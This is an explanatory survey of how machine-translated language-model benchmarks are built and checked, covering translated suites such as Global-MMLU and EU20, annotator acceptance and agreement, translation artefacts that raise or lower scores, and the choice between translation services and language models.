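# Quality control of machine-translated benchmarks: acceptance rates, annotator agreement and translation artefacts

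## Translated benchmarks and what can be checked about them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Researchers give the same questions to several language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare the results. An *item* is a question together with its answer options and answer key. A model's score is usually its accuracy, the percentage of items on which its answer matches the key. Most of the best-known benchmarks are in English, so anyone who wants to test a model in Polish or Bengali has to write a new benchmark or translate an existing one.

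Translation is the usual way to build tests that span many languages. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 multilingual benchmarks and counted each pairing of a dataset with a language as one case, so a test in forty languages counts forty times. Of these cases, 56% were translated from English, 36% were written natively and 8% were partially adapted. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) covers a much larger collection of non-English tests and reports that most use original text. The two results are compatible if native tests tend to cover one language or a few, and translated tests dozens.

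### Why translate instead of writing anew

The most obvious reason to translate a benchmark is that writing a new one for each language is expensive. It requires capable authors in every language, and models improve so fast that a new test may soon be too easy to be useful. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2024) give both reasons in *Towards Cross-Lingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, and add that tests made separately for each language leave no basis for comparison between languages. A Polish exam and a Danish exam differ in topic and difficulty, so if a model gets 70% on one and 65% on the other, nobody can tell which language it handles better.

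A *parallel benchmark* has the same items in every language. The difference between a model's English score and its score on the same items in another language is the *cross-language gap*, which is meant to measure only the model's command of that language. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* that, for example, mathematical reasoning a model learned from English text applies equally well in Swahili, so an ideal model would score the same in both. Keeping a benchmark parallel can require discarding items. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) cut every other language down to the rows available in the African-language versions of several tests, because those versions covered only a subset of the English rows.

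A parallel benchmark does not measure whether its questions matter to the people who speak the language. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 items in 57 subjects, includes questions on US history and US law, which are still about the United States after translation. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators read 2,850 MMLU items and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. *The Bitter Lesson* reports a correlation with local human judgement of 0.68 for tests localised for a community and 0.47 for translated tests.

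Evidence is mixed on how well scores on translated tests predict what users prefer. Thellmann and colleagues compared 17 models' average scores on their translated tests with the models' ratings in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous replies, and found correlations from 0.57 for Czech to 0.90 for Polish. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports slightly to moderately negative correlations for some multilingual tests that developers of frontier models use, and argues that such tests mostly measure reasoning and factual recall. The two studies used different tests and models, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Models that are far apart in ability may be easier to rank.

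### The main translated suites

Most of the translated material comes from five English tests: MMLU, ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a short text), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions with a common false answer).

In an early use of machine translation, OpenAI translated MMLU with Azure Translate, Microsoft's translation service, for its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company acknowledged that the translations were imperfect. Some lost subtle information, which may lower scores, and some kept proper nouns in English, which may raise them.

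*Okapi* (2023) is mainly a training project. Lai, Nguyen and colleagues built instruction-following models for many languages and, to test them, had ChatGPT translate ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. The published suite covers 26 languages besides English, all named in the paper. Singh and colleagues and the 2024 paper by Thellmann's group also give 26, but *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) gives 31 and adds TruthfulQA to the list of tests. The larger figure may include later additions to the released files.

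Thellmann's group created EU20 by translating all five tests into 20 European languages with DeepL, a commercial translation service. The first release had no systematic quality check, and the group later tried to supply an automatic one in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*.

OpenAI used professional human translators to produce MMMLU, a version of MMLU in 14 languages, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

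Global-MMLU covers English and 41 other languages, with a mixture of human and machine translation. Singh and colleagues first ran MMLU through Google Translate for all 41. Paid professionals then corrected the output in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and the team used OpenAI's MMMLU translations for ten more languages. Volunteers worked on another eleven, and sixteen remain pure machine translation. A language needed only 50 human-translated items to enter the volunteer group. Even in the four professional languages, annotators edited an average of 789 items, which Singh and colleagues report as 38.5% of the total. That implies a base of roughly 2,050 items per language, compared with 14,000 in the full test. Users should therefore check which items a person has seen, because a language's label does not show this.

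| Suite | English tests | Languages besides English | Who translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okapi | ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU | 26 | ChatGPT |
| EU20 | ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA | 20 | DeepL |
| MMMLU | MMLU | 14 | Professional translators |
| Global-MMLU | MMLU | 41 | Google Translate, with professional edits in 4 languages and volunteer edits in 11; MMMLU text in 10 |

### Four causes of a lower score

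An invented item reads, "A school buys 25 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 48 pencils, and a dozen pencils weigh 60 grams. How much do all the pencils weigh?" The answer key is 6000. If a model gets this right in English but wrong in language X, there are four places to look for the cause.

The model may be worse at following such a problem in X and multiply the wrong numbers, which is what the test is meant to detect. Or the translation may have turned "a dozen" into the word for "ten", in which case a model that reasons correctly will answer 7200 and be marked wrong. The English original also never names the unit, so a model that answers "6 kilograms" has the correct weight but doesn't match the answer key, and the wording in X may make that answer more likely. The model may also write "6.000", because X uses a point to separate thousands, and the scoring program may read it as 6.

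Over a whole benchmark these causes add up:

observed gap = model part + translation part + source part + scoring part

Four measurements of the gap give each part an exact value. G₀ is the gap as first measured, G₁ is the gap after repairing the scoring, G₂ is the gap after repairing the translations too, and G₃ is the gap after also repairing the English items and carrying those repairs into every language. The scoring part is then G₀ − G₁, the translation part is G₁ − G₂, and the source part is G₂ − G₃. The model part is the remaining gap, G₃.

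Any of the first three parts can be negative. A *source-side fault*, a defect already in the English item, lowers scores in both languages. If it lowers them equally, the gap doesn't change. It affects the gap only where the translation worsens or repairs the fault, and either change can be harmless, depending on the item. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found an ARC item that says "terrestrial plants" where the writer must have meant "planets", and the German version keeps the error. In another ARC item, the Danish translation smooths out the odd phrase "rate of speed".

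The main weakness of the scheme is that the model part is whatever remains after the known faults are accounted for. It therefore still includes every undetected fault and anything else that favours English, such as a model having seen the English test during training.

Peter and colleagues studied MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. On the original data, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points even though French has plenty of training text. A scoring program that could read French number formats raised the French score by 10.0 points and did not change the English score. Correcting the questions then added 8.4 points in French and 2.0 in English, which left a gap of 1.2 points, or three items. Of the original gap, scoring therefore accounts for 10.0 points, translation and source errors together for 6.4,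 and the model for at most 1.2. The 6.4 points can't be split between translation and source errors because the team corrected the translations and the English originals in one pass, changing 22 of the 250 English questions.

The split also depends a little on the order of repair. If the questions are corrected first, the same results attribute 6.0 points to the questions and 10.4 to the scoring. The 0.4-point difference between the two orders is one item on a test of this size. It could be larger on other data, so any published breakdown should state the order.

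French on MGSM is an extreme case, and cross-language gaps are not always caused by errors in the test. After all the corrections, GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, still scored 97.6% in English and 90.0% in Telugu. Machine translation does not always lower scores, either. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) compares human and machine translations of the same questions in 43 languages, and both models in the study were no less accurate on the machine translations. Accuracy also varied somewhat between languages on the human translations. On EU20, by contrast, Thellmann and colleagues associate a flagged translation error with a drop in accuracy of about six to eight percentage points on the affected item.

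### Acceptance, agreement and artefacts

A builder who wants to know the size of the translation part can check three things.

The *acceptance rate* is the share of reviewed translations that annotators judge good enough to use. For *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MultiQ* (2024), native speakers marked 200 machine-translated questions per language as correct or incorrect. They accepted 91.6% on average, but the rate was 99.0% for German and Italian and only 60.0% for Tagalog, so a high average does not mean that the translations are reliable in every language.

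An acceptance rate means little without the rule used to decide acceptance. For *MMLU-ProX* (2025), another parallel suite, pairs of translators rated samples from 1 to 5, and the team retranslated a subject when both gave it less than 3 on the same criterion. Under that rule, a subject rated 2 by one translator and 4 by the other is not retranslated, though it would be if both had to approve it.

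*Inter-annotator agreement* is the degree to which people who judge the same items independently give the same judgement. Measuring it requires at least two people per language. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used one native speaker per language to validate its translations, so it could not measure agreement. The simplest measure is the percentage of identical judgements. Because two people will often agree by chance, researchers usually add a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) reports both kinds of measure for two annotators in each of 38 languages, with 90.2% identical judgements and a mean kappa of 0.725.

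A *translation artefact* is any property of an item that results from translation and can change how models answer. Artefacts include translation errors and *translationese*, which is wording that is correct but that no native speaker would choose. Translationese can get past reviewers who check only for correctness, and several MultiQ annotators remarked that translations they had accepted were word-for-word renderings. The English proper nouns in the GPT-4 translations are also an artefact, and they may help the model. Annotators cannot tell by reading whether an artefact matters, because that depends on how it affects scores.

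Builders most easily misread high acceptance combined with low agreement. Suppose two native speakers each review the same 200 translations and accept 180 of them, or 90%. If they reject the same 20 items, the builder knows which ones to repair. If they reject entirely different items, they still agree on 160 of the 200, or 80%, but on none of the rejections. Nearly all the translations may be fine, with the rejections being slips or matters of taste. Or each annotator may be noticing a kind of fault that the other misses, such as wrong terminology or broken grammar, in which case 40 items need repair.

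In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), about 80% of the judged items received a "yes" from most annotators. Pairs of annotators agreed on 68–77% of judgements, depending on the language, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 to 0.28. The paper attributes the low corrected figures to the high share of "yes" answers, which would produce about 67% agreement by chance, and rejects the idea that the annotators worked at random. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the annotators could recognise the same failures.

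*Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) is closer to the second pattern. An untrained native speaker and a native researcher rated 50 translations for accuracy of meaning. Their average ratings were similar, at 3.64 and 3.84, but their kappa was only 0.004. The researcher and a linguist, both trained, reached a kappa of 0.67 on the same sentences. This shows that the sentences could be rated consistently, so the untrained rater was probably using the scale differently.

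Annotators can have high overall agreement and still disagree about which items are undecidable. For the *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), a human translation of a commonsense test, two annotators answered every item, with the option of marking it undecidable. Their kappa was 0.816, but one marked 22 items as undecidable and the other marked 106, with only eight in common.

### The order of work

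Producing a translated benchmark takes seven steps: translating, screening, reviewing, measuring agreement, testing the effect on scores, correcting and reporting. Automatic screening comes before human review because it takes little effort and finds faults that would waste annotators' time. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber screened EU20 and found that 327 of the 10,042 HellaSwag validation items had empty answer options in at least one language. Agreement has to be calculated from the annotators' independent judgements, before they discuss the items or anyone edits them, because discussion creates agreement that was not there before.

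The test on scores is the easiest step for builders to leave out. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of the negative effects of safety training in different languages, includes a version of this test. The team ran automatic quality scores on its translations and had native speakers rate 50 prompts per language. It then repeated the evaluation with back-translation to see whether judging the replies in the target language had biased the result. The measured effect changed by at most 0.07 in any cell and by almost nothing on average. This is evidence about how much scoring contributes to the gap, which ratings of the translations could not have provided.

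Correction then starts with the items that both the annotators' judgements and the scores suggest are faulty. A corrected item is a new item, so the models have to answer it again, and they also have to answer the English version again if its text changed. The report then includes the acceptance rate and the rule for accepting items, the agreement figure and the number of annotators per language, and the scores before and after correction.

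## How translation changes a test question

Translation can change a test item in at least six ways. Some lower scores, some raise them, and a few do either depending on the item. The number of translation faults in a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how far off its scores are.

### Changed meaning

The most obvious fault is a change in meaning. One MMLU item in EU20 uses "wrong" in the moral sense, but the French version translates it as *faux*, which means factually incorrect. In Danish, an ARC item about a shorter stopping distance became one about a shorter stopping time. In Slovenian, a GSM8K problem in feet and cubic feet became one in metres and cubic metres, and the calculation no longer works. Thellmann and colleagues collected these examples, in each of which a model solved the English item but failed the translated one.

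A single failure proves little, since models also fail items with good translations. But across nearly 5,000 answers, the eight models were about 6 to 11 percentage points less likely to solve the translation of an item they had solved in English if that translation had a flagged error.

A translation can change a question's meaning without changing its answer. In one GSM8K problem, a shop hires 60 seasonal workers to play elves in a Santa village. The Estonian version turns the elves into ghosts or goblins, which is absurd but leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Changing a unit, however, can change the answer. A Danish problem puts Tim's home 3 km from school where the English has 2 miles, so a model that calculates with 3 will not get the expected answer, which is based on 2. A Romanian problem prices almonds and walnuts by the kilogram where the English prices them by the pound. Thellmann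 and colleagues count this as breaking the calculation. But they also report that the unit is changed throughout the item, and if the quantities are in kilograms too, the answer is the same.

Other errors make a question contradict itself. An MMLU medical question describes a 14-year-old boy who is embarrassed because he has grown breasts. The French version later calls him *cette patiente*, a female patient, for whom the same symptom would suggest a different diagnosis. A model can still answer correctly if it relies on the word "boy". Professional translators make such errors too, and they produced the MGSM translations that Peter and colleagues had to correct.

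### Answers given away or blocked by grammar

Translators into many languages must specify things that English leaves open. Suppose Fred and George knock on Jane and Susan's door, "but they did not answer". English readers need common sense to work out who "they" are. A French translator has to choose between *ils*, for men or a mixed group, and *elles*, for women, and choosing *elles* gives away the answer. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (2016) proposed such sentences as a hard test for translation programs, and counted 33 puzzles in a collection of 144 that could plausibly take this form.

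The same property is a fault in a benchmark, because a gendered pronoun can give away the right answer or, if the translation program picks the wrong pronoun, point the model to the wrong one. German also requires gendered pronouns for objects. A shovel is feminine and a rake is masculine, so "it" has to become *sie* or *er*. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), the translation systems of the time handled such choices badly and wrongly chose the masculine more often than the feminine.

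WinoGrande, a commonsense test built on these puzzles, replaces the pronoun with a blank and gives two options to fill it, so a translation can give away the answer through the words around the blank instead. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) gives a Ukrainian example from MuBench, an automatically translated suite in 61 languages. In the example, people worry that wine will spoil the bed and the blanket, but one of the two stays clean. The verb after the blank, *bulo*, is neuter. The Ukrainian word for "bed" is also neuter, while the word for "blanket" is feminine, so anyone who knows the grammar can pick "bed", the correct answer, without reasoning about the wine. The repaired version lists all four possible endings of the verb, which hides the answer but makes the sentence unnatural in Ukrainian.

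In languages without grammatical gender, number and case can also give away the answer. The more detailed translation prompt for the *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* instructed the model to keep both options in the same number and case, and to replace an option if it could not make them match.

Blocked answers often arise when a program translates the options without seeing the question. One HellaSwag text describes a girl's high jump and breaks off at "We". In the Ukrainian version from Okapi, the correct ending begins "then we see", which gives "We then we see". The three wrong endings start with the verb, so they fit. A model that picks the most fluent ending will reject the right one. In the Ukrainian MMLU translations, the option "Only I", meaning that only statement I is true, became "only me". A Slovenian MMLU item gave two different options the same text. Even a model that knows the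 answer has to guess between them if one is the key, and if neither is, a model can rule out both because only one option can be correct.

Yukhymenko and colleagues tested four fairly small models on their own translations and on existing ones. If the models had been using leaks, removing them should have lowered the scores, but scores mostly rose on the new translations, by an average of 3.4 points for WinoGrande, 2.4 for ARC, 1.6 for HellaSwag and 0.9 for MMLU. In Ukrainian WinoGrande, three models gained and Google's Gemma 3 12B lost 3.9 points. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had scored 49.5% on the old Ukrainian version, about what guessing between two options would give, so it can't have been getting much help from the verb endings.

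This doesn't show that leaks are harmless, because the new translations also fixed many other faults, and those fixes could easily outweigh the effect of removing a few leaks. A stronger model might also make better use of the grammatical clues. To measure the effect of leaks alone, a benchmark builder would have to score models on the same translation twice, with and without the revealing endings.

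### Lost word overlap

A translation can be correct in every sentence and still remove a pattern that models use. The best-known case comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). XNLI tests this task in 15 languages. Its items were first written in English, and professional translators then translated the premises and hypotheses separately.

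Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) showed in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* that translating the two sentences of a pair separately can reduce the number of words they share. This affects models trained on English examples, which had learned to answer "entailment" when two sentences share many words. For the invented pair "The boy kicked the ball into the garden" and "The boy kicked a ball", one Spanish translator may write *niño* and *pelota* in the first sentence, and another, who sees only the second, may write *chico* and *balón*. Both translations are correct, but the sentences no longer share these nouns, so a model that relies on shared words is less likely to answer "entailment".

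The predictions of XLM-R, a multilingual model of the time, fit this account. One third of the items are entailments. The model predicted "entailment" for 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% of the items in the other languages, where it predicted "neutral" too often.

The team then changed the training data. They machine-translated the English training examples into Finnish, and in some runs back into English, always translating premise and hypothesis separately. Models trained on these pairs, which had less overlap between premise and hypothesis, did better on XNLI. Even training on Finnish alone raised XLM-R's average from 81.0% to 83.4%, although Finnish is not one of the XNLI languages. According to the paper's figures, the gap between English and the other languages shrank from 10.0 to 7.3 points.

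Two checks support the explanation. In the first, native speakers wrote a new test of 2,490 items directly in Spanish. Training on translated text brought no clear gain on that test, so the benefit is specific to translated tests. The second check used an English test designed to mislead models that count shared words. XLM-R's accuracy on it rose from 67.3% to 76.7% after training on English text that had been translated into Finnish and back. The same training made the model much worse at recognising opposites, so it had not simply become better at inference.

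With these methods and a correction for the skewed predictions, Artetxe and colleagues beat the best earlier XNLI results by 4.3 points for models that read the test in machine-translated English, and by 2.8 points for models that read it in the target language. These gains came from adapting the models, so they only roughly indicate how much the lost overlap had lowered scores. The researchers also raise the fair objection that translation could be said to have removed an artefact here instead of adding one, since the shortcut was a flaw in the English data. The cross-language gap is the same under either description, because the English version offers help that the translation does not.

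*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) describes how large language models also tend to use this shortcut. New tests still contain the cue. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test about Southeast Asian cultures, entailment pairs share the most words even after the builders filtered the items to reduce the difference. A rule based only on shared words reaches an F1 score (a measure of correct classification) of 54% on the three-way choice.

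It is less certain whether translating the sentences separately still lowers current models' scores. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave the same XNLI items to 25 recent open-weight models. The models averaged 91.2% in English, 81.2% in the professional translation and 87.1% in a new translation by a language model. The ten-point gap between English and the professional translation is about as large as XLM-R's in 2020, though the models and languages differ. A program that translates both sentences together would tend to keep their shared words, which would fit the older explanation. But Du and colleagues did not test word overlap, and they suggest a broader cause, that machine translations stay closer to the English. Their results on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test that does not involve judging entailment, favour the broader cause, with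 accuracy of 94.1% on the human translation and 97.7% on the machine translation.

### Translationese and flattened idiom

According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), the word "translationese" dates from 1986, and simple programs can tell translated text from native text and identify the language it was translated from. In the HellaSwag item about the high jump, the girl "makes it over the bar" in English, but the Ukrainian in the Okapi version is closer to "having passed across the crossbar", which readers can understand but nobody would use to describe a jump.

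Such wording can make an item easier because the clause order, word choice and literal images stay close to the English original, and most models perform best in English. That would explain why Du and colleagues found higher scores on the machine translation in all 23 pairs of benchmark and language they compared, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. The advantage is tiny in *mmPISA-bench*, where Google Translate's version of the questions raised the average score from 92.3% to 92.8% for Anthropic's Claude models and from 89.5% to 90.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. That benchmark has only 25 questions, and its official translations may be closer to the original than XNLI's human translations are, because they go through unusually thorough checks.

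Translation can also make an item harder. *Translation Deserves Better* (2024) studied questions about images, machine-translated from Korean into English. It examined 200 translated questions that one model got wrong, although it had answered the human-written English versions correctly, and that a second model, trained on machine-translated text, got right. Native speakers found no serious translation error in more than 60% of the 200, and most of these were paraphrases. Because the questions were selected this way, the share can't be generalized to all translated questions. The models were also much weaker than today's.

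Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tried to isolate the effect of wording. They told a language model to rewrite 119 Chinese MMMLU items in more natural Chinese without changing the content, options or answer key, then tested both versions. The more natural wording raised accuracy by 10.3 points on items they had marked as sensitive to translation and lowered it by 1.5 points on those marked as insensitive. Across all items, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.1, so there may be no overall effect.

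The contrast between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three OpenAI models used to sort the items are also three of the five behind the averages. An item counted as sensitive if all three solved it in English and at least one failed it in Chinese, and as insensitive if all three solved both versions. Almost any rewording gives another chance to a model that failed a sensitive item, but these models' scores on the insensitive items can only stay the same or fall. A better design would choose the items with one set of models and measure the effect with another.

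Idioms are especially vulnerable to mistranslation. In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) asked five native speakers in each of 15 languages to rate seven language models' translations of marketing emails. On a scale from 0 to 3, idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45, against about 2.2 for holidays and cultural concepts. The models also left idioms in English more often than any other kind of phrase. The study covers only four idioms and four puns, none of them from test questions, but idioms would cause similar problems in a test. If a question asks what "to let the cat out of the bag" means, a word-for-word translation may be unanswerable in the new language, while a translation that replaces the idiom with "to reveal a secret" gives the answer away.

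### Faults already in the English

Some odd wording comes from the English original. The German ARC item kept the phrase "terrestrial plants", while the Danish one corrected "rate of speed". Such a correction can make the translated item easier than the English one, which narrows or even reverses the score gap between the two languages.

Thellmann and colleagues estimate that a fault in the English item is associated with a drop of about 3.5 to 3.8 points in accuracy on the translated item, roughly half the drop associated with a translation error. The estimate is uncertain, as most of its confidence intervals include zero. This is partly because the analysis controls for whether the model answered the English item correctly, which already captures much of the effect of an English fault.

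People who check translations can mistake a flaw in the English source for a translation error. In the same study, about 8% of the passages that professional translators marked as translation errors overlapped with places where the English was odd. For Mistral Large, one of the language models doing the same job, the figure was 14%. If someone then "corrects" such a passage in only one language, the item in that language no longer matches the English.

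### Correct translations of American questions

An MMLU law question concerns a 200-acre tract of land. The Danish translation gives the area first as 200 acres and later as 200 hectares, which is about two and a half times as large. A translator can easily correct the unit, but the question will still be about American property law. In another law question, the "estates" of two dead people sue a company. The Romanian translation uses a word for personal wealth, not for a legal entity that can sue. Even a careful translator would find this hard to fix, because the reader's own legal system may not have an equivalent entity.

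The translation of such an item does what it should, so it doesn't make scores too high or too low, but it can be unclear what those scores measure. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 models on translated MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Translated MMLU ranked the models in almost the same order as local tests of ordinary school and university subjects, with a rank correlation of up to 0.89. The correlation was 0.51 for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events. A model's translated MMLU score did not significantly improve predictions of its SwedishFacts score once its size and general command of Swedish were taken into account. SwedishFacts is also the only one of the tests without answer options, so the format may explain some of the difference.

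American content may also disadvantage models that are strong in local material. Lin and colleagues found that two Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, scored 7.8 and 12.5 points higher on Chinese regional exams than on translated MMMLU. Three OpenAI models scored about the same on both, and a third Chinese model showed no reliable difference. The exams and MMMLU contain different questions, so the two models' higher exam scores could be due to familiarity with Chinese exams as much as to any disadvantage from American content.

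### What a reviewer has to have in view

A native speaker who reads only the translation will notice broken grammar, unnatural phrasing and American settings. They will also notice contradictions within the text, such as the boy who becomes a female patient or the acres that become hectares.

A reader who sees only the translation has no reason to question *faux*, a question about stopping time, or Tim's 3 km, because the sentences are fluent and the errors show only when compared with the English. The same is true of a history question whose period, 600 to 1450 C.E., became B.C.E. in French. In the most extreme case, Lin and colleagues found two history items in MMMLU whose Chinese and English versions were entirely different questions. Some of these faults can be detected without a human reader. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) reports defective items in Chinese, Thai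 and Bengali that were found by comparing the numbers in each translation.

To spot another group of artefacts, a reviewer needs to see the options and the answer key. The Ukrainian sentence about the bed looks normal until the reader sees that the alternative is feminine, and only the key shows whether the grammar helps or misleads the model. Lost word overlap is the hardest to spot because each sentence is correct on its own, so the reviewer has to compare the premise with the hypothesis in both languages.

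| Change | Example | Likely effect on the translated score | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning, fluent text | Moral "wrong" becomes *faux* | Lower, if it affects the answer | Beside the English |
| Contradiction within the text | Boy becomes *cette patiente* | Lower or none | Translation alone |
| Answer given away | Neuter verb points to "bed" | Higher | Beside the options and key |
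| Answer blocked | "We then we see" | Lower | Beside the options and key |
| Lost word overlap | *Niño* in one sentence, *chico* in the other | Lower on entailment items | Both sentences, beside the English |
| Translationese | "Having passed across the crossbar" | Higher or lower | Translation alone |
| English fault kept | "Terrestrial plants" | Lower, usually in English too | Beside the English |
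| English fault repaired | "Rate of speed" becomes "speed" | Higher or none | Beside the English |
| American content | 200-acre tract | Depends on the model | Translation alone |

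## Translating the questions: systems, context and structure

Translation programs often make these mistakes because they lack the information a reviewer would need to notice them. Builders can prevent many faults before review by choosing a good system, giving it the whole item and checking that no part is missing from the translation.

### Translation service or language model

Benchmark builders can use a dedicated translation service, such as DeepL or Google Translate, or a general language model. The older suites allow a direct comparison because EU20 used DeepL and Okapi used ChatGPT on the same English items. Thellmann and colleagues scored both versions of ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag in ten languages with xCOMET-XXL, a model trained to rate translations from 0 to 1.

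DeepL had a higher median score than ChatGPT in every language on ARC (by 0.009 to 0.054) and MMLU (by 0.012 to 0.086). In most of these comparisons, DeepL scored higher on 55% to 71% of the items, so ChatGPT's translation was at least as good on the rest. On HellaSwag, DeepL led in six languages and ChatGPT led in French, Romanian and Spanish, with no reliable difference in Italian. The researchers suggest ChatGPT may have led in those three because its style suits colloquial text in some Romance languages.

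They also ranked three translations of MMLU, adding Global-MMLU, on 2,378 shared items in German, French, Italian, Romanian and Spanish. DeepL had the highest median score in all five languages. The ranking does not show that DeepL beats Google Translate. The paper treats Global-MMLU as human-edited Google Translate output, but Singh and colleagues took its German and Italian text from OpenAI's professional translation. DeepL therefore outscored human translators by 0.96 to 0.95 in German and 0.92 to 0.91 in Italian, which may reflect the scoring model more than the translations.

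The significance test on this ranking is fragile too. With five languages, two systems must differ by at least 1.48 in average rank for the difference to be significant. DeepL's average was 1.0, ChatGPT's 2.4 and Global-MMLU's 2.6, so only DeepL's lead over Global-MMLU is significant. In Spanish, ChatGPT's median was 0.92 and Global-MMLU's 0.91. If those two had swapped ranks, DeepL's lead would have been significant over ChatGPT instead of Global-MMLU. A further comparison used Global-MMLU as the reference translation and measured how close the other two were to it. DeepL was closer than ChatGPT in four languages, by 0.015 to 0.029, and there was no clear difference in Spanish.

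All of this concerns GPT-3.5, the old language model that produced Okapi's translations and was behind ChatGPT in early 2023. Language models have since overtaken the translation services. WMT24++, a 2025 study cited by Yukhymenko and colleagues, found that the best language models beat both DeepL and Google Translate in every language pair tested.

Other results from 2025 were more mixed. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) uses automatic scores to rank the systems in an annual translation competition on a scale where 1 is best. The ranking includes three online services under code names. From English into Czech, Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.4) and GPT-4.1 (3.9) ranked well ahead of the best service (10.2). Into Egyptian Arabic, the best service (6.4) was about level with GPT-4.1 (6.5), and into Bhojpuri, a language with little training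 text, the best service (4.1) was ahead of GPT-4.1 (5.5). Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the services in all three languages.

By 2026 strong language models scored far higher than translation services. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.2 on texts from that year's competition. Microsoft Translator scored 66.5, and two Chinese services scored lower. Small language models did not share this lead, with Gemma 4 E4B scoring 65.4. Language models did the scoring, and they may favour translations by other language models.

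Human ratings show the same pattern, though. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,456 examples that most translation systems get wrong, and 22 annotators rated translations of a sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 77.0 out of 100, compared with 39.4 for Google Translate and 81.4 for human translators. Contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten systems failed on it, so the difference between the two systems is probably smaller on ordinary exam questions. Most of the examples are also translated into English, while benchmark builders usually translate from English.

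The same study weakens the older case for DeepL, which rests on a scorer from the COMET family. An earlier member of that family scored Google Translate above Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 69.8 to 64.6, and scored the human translations lowest. *Hy-MT3* reports that in the 2026 competition, xCOMET-XXL matched human judgements less closely than chrF, which simply counts the character sequences a translation shares with a reference. For a builder starting now, a strong current language model is the better choice, though it's worth also testing a translation service for languages with little training text, where the 2025 results were closer.

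### Whether models favour their own translations

Singh and colleagues used Google Translate for all 41 languages, although they knew that language models had begun to overtake it in some widely used ones. One reason was its better record in languages with little training text. In their comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google Translate also scored higher on chrF++, a variant of chrF, in every subject. But their main concern was that a benchmark translated by one of the tested models might give that model an unfair advantage, because language models tend to favour text that they have generated themselves.

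The research behind this concern is mostly about models that judge texts, and a model that answers a multiple-choice question isn't judging how well it is written. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) offers some closer evidence, because it studies models that write a translation test and then take it. Each model has characteristic word sequences and stylistic habits, and it translates text that shares them more accurately. This advantage is very small in languages with plenty of training text, but it grows in other languages, where a model relies on a narrow set of patterns. A model that translates an existing exam has less freedom than one that writes new text, so the advantage should be smaller, but the languages most at risk are probably the same.

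Results from Yukhymenko and colleagues allow a rough check of whether Gemini's translations favour Google's models. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate WinoGrande into seven languages, and compared models' scores on these translations with scores on older machine translations. If Gemini's wording favours Google's models, the Gemma 3 models should gain the most. Averaged over the seven languages, the two Gemma models gained 5.5 and 5.2 points, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gained 5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B gained 1.8. Llama gained as much as the Gemma models, so there is no sign of an advantage for Google's models. The check is weak because Gemma and Gemini are different models, and because Qwen's small gain shows that other differences matter a lot.

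Avoiding language models altogether made more sense when translation services translated about as well. Now it means accepting more errors to prevent a bias of unknown size. It is better to translate with a model that the benchmark will not rank. If that is impossible, the builder can have another developer's model translate a few hundred of the same items and check whether the ranking of the tested models changes.

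### What the system gets to see

The simplest method translates the question and each answer option separately. Yukhymenko and colleagues report that Global-MMLU's questions and answers were translated this way with Google Translate, and they attribute many grammatical mismatches to the method. Separate translation can also lead to the wrong technical term. In one existing Ukrainian translation of MMLU, the "aquatic" in "aquatic organism" became an adjective meaning "watery", as in watery soup. The answer option alone gives a translation program little indication that the question is about biology.

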